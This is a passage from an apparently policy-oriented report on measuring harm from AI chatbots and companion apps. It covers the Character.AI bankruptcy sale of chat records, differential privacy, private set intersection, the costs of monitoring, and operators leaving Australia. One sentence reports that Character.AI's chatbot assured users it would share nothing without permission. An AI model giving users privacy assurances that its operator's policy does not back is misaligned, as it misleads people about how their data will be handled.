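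### The dispute over Character.AI's chat records

Monitoring can create sensitive records that remain after the promises made to the people who wrote them have lapsed. This risk became a legal issue in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In late October 2026, the part of the US Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies warned that the company's privacy policy was "ambiguous" about selling chats. Smalley reports that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would share nothing without their permission.

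The court then ordered that an independent ombudsman be appointed to advise it on how a sale would affect users' privacy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). On 23 November, 42 attorneys general challenged the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes records that link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore Character.AI's privacy policy and users' requests to delete data, and could resell the data.

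The risk scores are an especially difficult problem for supporters of monitoring, because a company that looks for users in danger creates a list of them, which a buyer might acquire if the company goes bankrupt. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the advocacy group EPIC, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that it was not selling data to a data buyer. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data, which addresses the states' demand about children's chats but does not by itself limit what the buyer may do with adults' chats. The company does say the buyer is committed to its privacy standards.

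The announcement does not specify what will happen to the teenagers' records. Deleting them would protect the teenagers' privacy but could destroy some of the best evidence of how a companion app affected them before the ban. As a compromise, an independent body could calculate an agreed set of counts before deletion and keep only those.

The sale also shows that secrecy does not always protect users. The states complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given to the court, the states or the public. Regulators could require companies to disclose such failures without releasing users' chats.

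### Counting people without exposing their chats

One reply to the privacy objection is that monitors need only totals, not conversations. California's reports must not contain personal information, and Anthropic's research tool drops groups with too few people. But even a total can identify someone. If a small app reports four flagged users one week and five the next, anyone who knows who joined in the second week may be able to guess who the fifth user is.

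Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each published count. With one common version:

typical size of the noise (standard deviation) = √2 ÷ ε

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At an ε of 0.1, including one person changes the probability of any published result by at most about 11%, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. Noise of that size hardly affects a count of 10,000 people on ChatGPT, but it makes a count of five meaningless. The method works worst for small apps, which are already the hardest to monitor. A regulator could combine the counts from several small apps before publishing, but that would hide which app was dangerous.

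Aggregation also protects only what a company publishes, not the original chats on its servers. The company could reduce the privacy risk by deleting chats sooner, or by storing weekly totals instead of a permanent score for each user, but it could then no longer notice a delusion that develops over months.

Consent protects users in a different way, because panel members know that researchers are recording them and can leave. Few Character.AI users, by contrast, could have expected a bankruptcy sale. But consent makes the sample less representative, and donors cannot consent for friends or parents whose secrets also appear in their chats. Any organisation that holds donated chats would also need binding rules for what happens to them if it closes.

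Two companies can use a technique called private set intersection to count the users they have in common without showing each other their lists. Each company uses a secret key to scramble its users' email addresses into codes, then sends the codes to the other company, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the final code, so an address on both lists ends up as the same code. If the companies shuffle the codes, they can count the matches without learning which users they share.

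If OpenAI and a companion app did this, they could avoid counting the same person twice, unless that person signed up with different email addresses. They would also need a minimum list size, because a company could otherwise submit a single address and learn whether that person used the other service. Comparing lists of flagged users would be riskier than comparing all users, since both companies would first have to create lists like the one in Character.AI's records.

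### Who pays and who leaves

Monitoring would burden small companies more than large ones. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven staff, none of them assigned only to safety. A yearly report could take up a noticeable share of their time, while the expense would be negligible for OpenAI. Exempting small companies would save them money but leave out many of the products that other sources don't cover. A regulator could instead ask small operators for a few basic numbers, such as monthly users and crisis referrals, and test their products itself.

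Surveys and panels have no obvious funder, because the results benefit everyone and may embarrass the companies best able to pay. Screening 130,000 people to compare rare crises on two kinds of product would cost $650,000 at an assumed $5 a person, and the survey would have to be repeated to show a trend. Companies could fund research directly. Common Sense Media's dispute with OpenAI shows that company funding does not prevent a critical report, but that readers will ask about the funding. A compulsory levy would give companies less influence over which studies go ahead. Ofcom already recovers the cost of online safety regulation through fees on large companies.

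Reporting duties are less likely than restrictions to drive users away, because an annual report does not change users' conversations with the AI. SB 243 also has requirements that users will notice, such as a default reminder to take a break at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors (California Legislature, *Bill Text*). If some of these minors left for an unregulated app, the reporting duty would probably not be the reason.

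Operators may be more likely than users to leave. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was discussing the rules with it and two weeks before the formal notice. Before that, the site had responded to some Australian searches with a message that said certain content was restricted by law and suggested using a VPN, which makes a person appear to be in another country. Someone who followed this advice could keep using the site without being counted as an Australian user.

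eSafety's survey suggests that 0.4% of Australian children had ever used Chub AI. That would be about 10,000 children, although the estimate rests on about eight respondents. A survey or panel could still find those who kept using the site, because it asks the child and not the company.

### Combining the layers

In the worked example of displacement, an assistant's provider saw its count of harmed users fall from 9 to 5.6 after a restriction, while total harm rose from 14 to 20.6. A layered system could have caught the increase. A panel would show that 200 vulnerable users had moved to companion apps, and product tests would show how those apps replied to people in crisis. These findings wouldn't prove that more people had been harmed, but they would give researchers a reason to check data from hospitals and crisis lines before the provider declared success.

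Provider data could give a warning within days, a panel within weeks, and health records perhaps within a year. Researchers could use cases that appear in several sources to estimate how many cases they had missed, but only if the sources recorded the product in the same way.

The table shows which conversations each layer could cover under the five ways of holding records. Neither compulsory reports nor shared provider data cover conversations with models that run on the user's own computer. Product tests can show how a downloaded model behaves but not who uses it, so evidence about its users has to come from the users themselves, or from people who treat them or investigate their deaths.

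| Layer | Lab's own chatbot | App using a lab's model | App running its own model | Jailbroken chat on a hosted service | Model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Yes | Yes, from the app's operator | Yes, if the regulator can reach the operator | Only if the company detects it | No |
| Shared provider data | Yes | Yes, if the operator joins | Yes, if the operator joins | Only if the company detects it | No |
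| Product tests | Replies only | Replies only | Replies only | Some replies | Replies only |
| Incident databases | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it |
| Repeated surveys | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the survey asks | If the survey asks |
| Panels that log use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use, but not the jailbreak | If the software covers the computer |
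| Donated chats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the user saved them |
| Clinics and crisis lines | If staff ask | If staff ask | If staff ask | If staff ask | If staff ask |
| Death investigations | If investigators check | If investigators check | If investigators check | If investigators check | If they can examine the computer |
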